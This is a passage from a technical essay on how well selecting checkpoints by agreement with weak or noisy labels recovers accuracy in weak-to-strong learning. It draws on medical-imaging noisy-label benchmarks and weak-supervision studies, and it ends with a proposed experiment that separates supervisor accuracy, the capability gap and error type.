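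A short search found no weak-to-strong experiments from 2025 or 2026 that report both the checkpoint chosen on weak labels and the best checkpoint. Some papers from this period fix the length of training in advance, so they never choose between checkpoints. The 2023 measurement is therefore the only one found so far, and other evidence has to come from neighbouring fields.

### Real labelling errors in medical images

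Ma and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for medical images. They trained image classifiers on noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy and with ten methods designed for such labels. For each method they report the best test accuracy during the run, the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on noisy validation labels, and the average test accuracy over the last few epochs, all averaged over three random seeds.

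Three of the datasets contain real labelling errors. In DRTiD, community health workers graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and a consensus of experts supplied the correct grades. Kaggle DR+ is a larger collection of retinal photographs that a team including more than ten ophthalmologists later re-graded. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, software extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports, and eight radiologists labelled the test images directly.

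The table gives the results for ordinary training. Its last column divides the gain from noisy selection over the last epochs by the gain that the best epoch would have brought:

| Dataset | Best epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy labels | Last epochs | Share of available gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% | 86% |
| Kaggle DR+ | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 31% |
| CheXpert | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% | None (a loss) |

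On DRTiD, choosing the epoch with noisy validation labels prevented most of the damage from long training. The training set has only 1,600 images, so the damage was probably memorisation, which held-out labels can detect even when some of them are wrong. On Kaggle DR+, the captured share was close to the third that Burns and colleagues found. On CheXpert, the chosen epoch was worse than the last ones and nearly 9 points below the best.

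CheXpert also comes closest to weak supervision, because a program applying fixed rules produced its training labels. Ma and colleagues treated findings that the program marked as uncertain as negative in training, while the radiologists who labelled the test set counted findings they thought uncertain but likely as positive. If the validation labels follow the training rule, a model that learns to call doubtful findings negative will score better on validation and worse on the test. This could explain the poor result, but they didn't investigate it. The 2.8-point loss compared with the last epochs is also no larger than the variation between runs.

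Ordinary training and the ten special methods, each tested on three datasets, give 33 comparisons. Selecting on noisy labels did better than the last epochs in 20 of them, by up to 13.5 points, and worse in the other 13, by at most 2.8 points. On average, the chosen epoch was 2.6 points above the last epochs and 3.5 points below the best one, so noisy selection achieved a little over 40% of the available gain. This is a reasonable argument for using the rule to decide when to stop if correct labels are unavailable, even though it usually misses the best epoch.

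Ma and colleagues' results with artificial errors look quite different. They made half of the labels wrong in PathMNIST, a nine-class set of colorectal tissue images. An ordinary classifier chosen on noisy labels reached 76.3% accuracy. The best epoch reached 76.6% and the last epochs averaged 56.5%, so selection captured nearly all of the possible gain over the last epochs.

The way they created these errors explains part of the difference. A model trained on correct labels determined which wrong label an image was likely to get, but the chance of getting a wrong label was drawn at random around the overall error rate, regardless of what the image showed. A classifier could therefore learn which classes look alike, but not which images had wrong labels. Real health workers and weak supervisors, by contrast, make their mistakes on particular kinds of items.

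Some of the benchmark's numbers are inconsistent. In several cases, the epoch chosen on noisy labels has a higher accuracy than the best epoch, which is impossible if both come from the same runs. For example, one method on blood-cell images has a best accuracy of 85.0% but 90.5% at the chosen epoch. Ma and colleagues also report a 15.45-point gap between the chosen and last epochs for one method on DRTiD, but their table shows 1.8 points. No chosen epoch beats the best one on the three real datasets, so the averages above are probably accurate to within about a point, but small differences between methods deserve little weight.

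### Choosing settings as well as stopping points

Results on text are less favourable to the criterion. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied methods for training language models on weak labels, most of which came from hand-written rules such as keyword lists. It used eight datasets and five random seeds. Selection covered both the training settings and when to stop, so the test was broader than that of Burns and colleagues.

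When the researchers selected models using weak validation labels, the chosen models were barely better than the weak labels themselves, which in the terms of weak-to-strong learning is a PGR close to 0. They were also no better than models with randomly chosen settings. The methods did well only when the researchers selected on clean validation labels.

Two features of this setup probably made the result worse than in the GPT-4 experiments. A model can easily learn to copy a keyword rule, as in the film-review example, and settings such as the learning rate and the strength of a method's safeguards against noise affect how closely it copies the rule. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two, and the problem may be milder when the supervisor is a neural network rather than a set of rules.

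Zhu and colleagues also question what a comparison with clean validation labels measures, since anyone who has clean labels for selection could train on them instead. *Weaker Than You Think* reports that training on them mostly eliminated the advantage of the sophisticated weak-label methods, even with only five clean examples per class. A later benchmark, *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), counts weak labels as useful only if a model that uses them does significantly better than one trained on the validation labels alone.

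The same choice arises in weak-to-strong learning if a developer can get some correct labels. In a relevant experiment on a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues took large models already fine-tuned on weak labels and trained a linear classifier on the models' internal features with ground truth. This classifier was 78% accurate on average. The same kind of classifier on a model without any fine-tuning reached 72%, and full fine-tuning on ground truth reached 82%.

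The 78% was also noticeably better than the accuracy of the weakly trained students' own answers, so the students had learned features that separated right from wrong answers better than their final outputs did. Correct labels may therefore recover part of the accuracy that students lose by copying, and using the labels this way might raise accuracy more than using them to pick a better checkpoint. Burns and colleagues didn't compare the two uses.

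### What the size of the loss depends on

The misranking rule for two possible answers also gives an upper limit on what a wrong choice can cost. The criterion rejects the more accurate candidate only if its lead in overrides, $y$, is larger than its lead on items where the supervisor is right, $x$. The accuracy lost is $x + y$, which is then less than $2y$. With $p$ as the supervisor's accuracy and $r$ as the share of its errors that a candidate overrides,

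$$\text{loss} < 2(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

If the candidates differ by 0.2 in the share of the supervisor's errors they override, a wrong choice lowers accuracy by less than 4 points with a 90% accurate supervisor, 12 points with a 70% accurate one, and 16 points with a 60% accurate one. Candidates A and B from the earlier example also differ by 0.2, and choosing B over A with a 70% accurate supervisor lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. These limits assume a validation set large enough that chance does not affect the choice.

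The medical benchmark fits this pattern. On PathMNIST with errors that depended on the image, the average shortfall behind the best epoch over all 11 training methods grew with the share of wrong labels:

| Share of wrong labels | Average shortfall behind the best epoch |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 3.7 points |
| 90% | 10.3 points |

At 90%, the correct label was rarely the most common one for a given kind of image, so both training and selection relied on misleading information, and no method reached 30% accuracy even at its best epoch.

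Measuring the loss in PGR can make its dependence on supervisor accuracy look weaker than it is, or even reverse it. With a 90% supervisor and a 95% ceiling, losing 2 points of accuracy means losing 40 points of PGR. With a 60% supervisor and a 90% ceiling, losing 6 points of accuracy means losing only 20 points of PGR. Comparisons between supervisors should therefore report both accuracy and PGR.

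The effect of the capability gap is less clear. Results on language tasks and reward modelling both suggest that accuracy losses are larger when the student is much more capable than its supervisor, yet larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's errors at the end of training. One explanation that fits all these findings is that a highly capable student reaches high accuracy early in training, before it has learned much about its supervisor's mistakes, and so has more accuracy to lose. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a larger gap in these experiments often comes with a smaller and less accurate supervisor, and the larger losses could come from the worse labels instead.

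In longer runs, the criterion becomes more useful if students memorise individual examples, as they probably did on DRTiD, but it reduces accuracy more if they learn their supervisor's systematic errors. Burns and colleagues trained their students on language tasks for only two epochs, so their figures may understate how much accuracy the criterion would lose in a long run.

### An experiment to separate the causes

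Published experiments usually change supervisor accuracy, the capability gap and the type of error together. A study could vary them independently and use ground truth only to measure the outcome:

1. Fine-tune the same small model on three different amounts of correct data. This gives three supervisors of different accuracy but similar ability. For each one, make a second set of labels by flipping correct labels at random until the error rate is the same.
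2. Train students of three sizes on every set of labels. Student size then changes the capability gap while the labels stay fixed.
3. Train each student for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and save checkpoints often. Cutting the record off after one, two, four and eight epochs gives four training lengths from a single run.
4. Choose one checkpoint by agreement with held-out weak labels. Find the most accurate checkpoint on half of the ground-truth test set, then measure both on the other half.

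On ten tasks with three random seeds, this takes 540 training runs. At every checkpoint, the researchers should also record accuracy separately on items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong, since a drop in how many times the model overrides the supervisor would show that copying is the cause.

*Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of how validation criteria affect the choice of checkpoint, already uses much of the method needed for a weak-to-strong version. It compares the selected checkpoint's test performance with the best test performance in the complete run. It also distinguishes between choosing a checkpoint after the run has finished and stopping once the validation score has failed to improve for a while. A rule that stops too soon can miss a later improvement whatever labels it uses, as probably happened in Toner and Storkey's tests on photographs of similar classes. Choosing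 after the run has finished would separate the accuracy lost this way from the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The study also compares selection by loss with selection by the target metric, and the weak-to-strong version could do the same with cross-entropy and accuracy against the weak labels.

Comparing real weak labels with randomly flipped labels of equal accuracy would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from errors that a student can learn. If only supervisor accuracy mattered, the loss would be the same for both. If learnable errors are the main cause, the loss should grow with training length for real labels but stay near zero for flipped ones once the validation set is large enough. If the loss grew with student size on identical labels, that would suggest that the capability gap between student and supervisor contributes.

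The last factor to add is the confidence weight, which directly controls copying. Repeating every run with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would bring the total to 2,160 runs. The researchers would then select the checkpoint with the highest agreement from all the checkpoints at all four weights, and compare it with the most accurate one. If the earlier analysis is right, selecting by agreement would usually lead to a weight of 0, and the loss in accuracy would be largest for the biggest students with the weakest supervisors.
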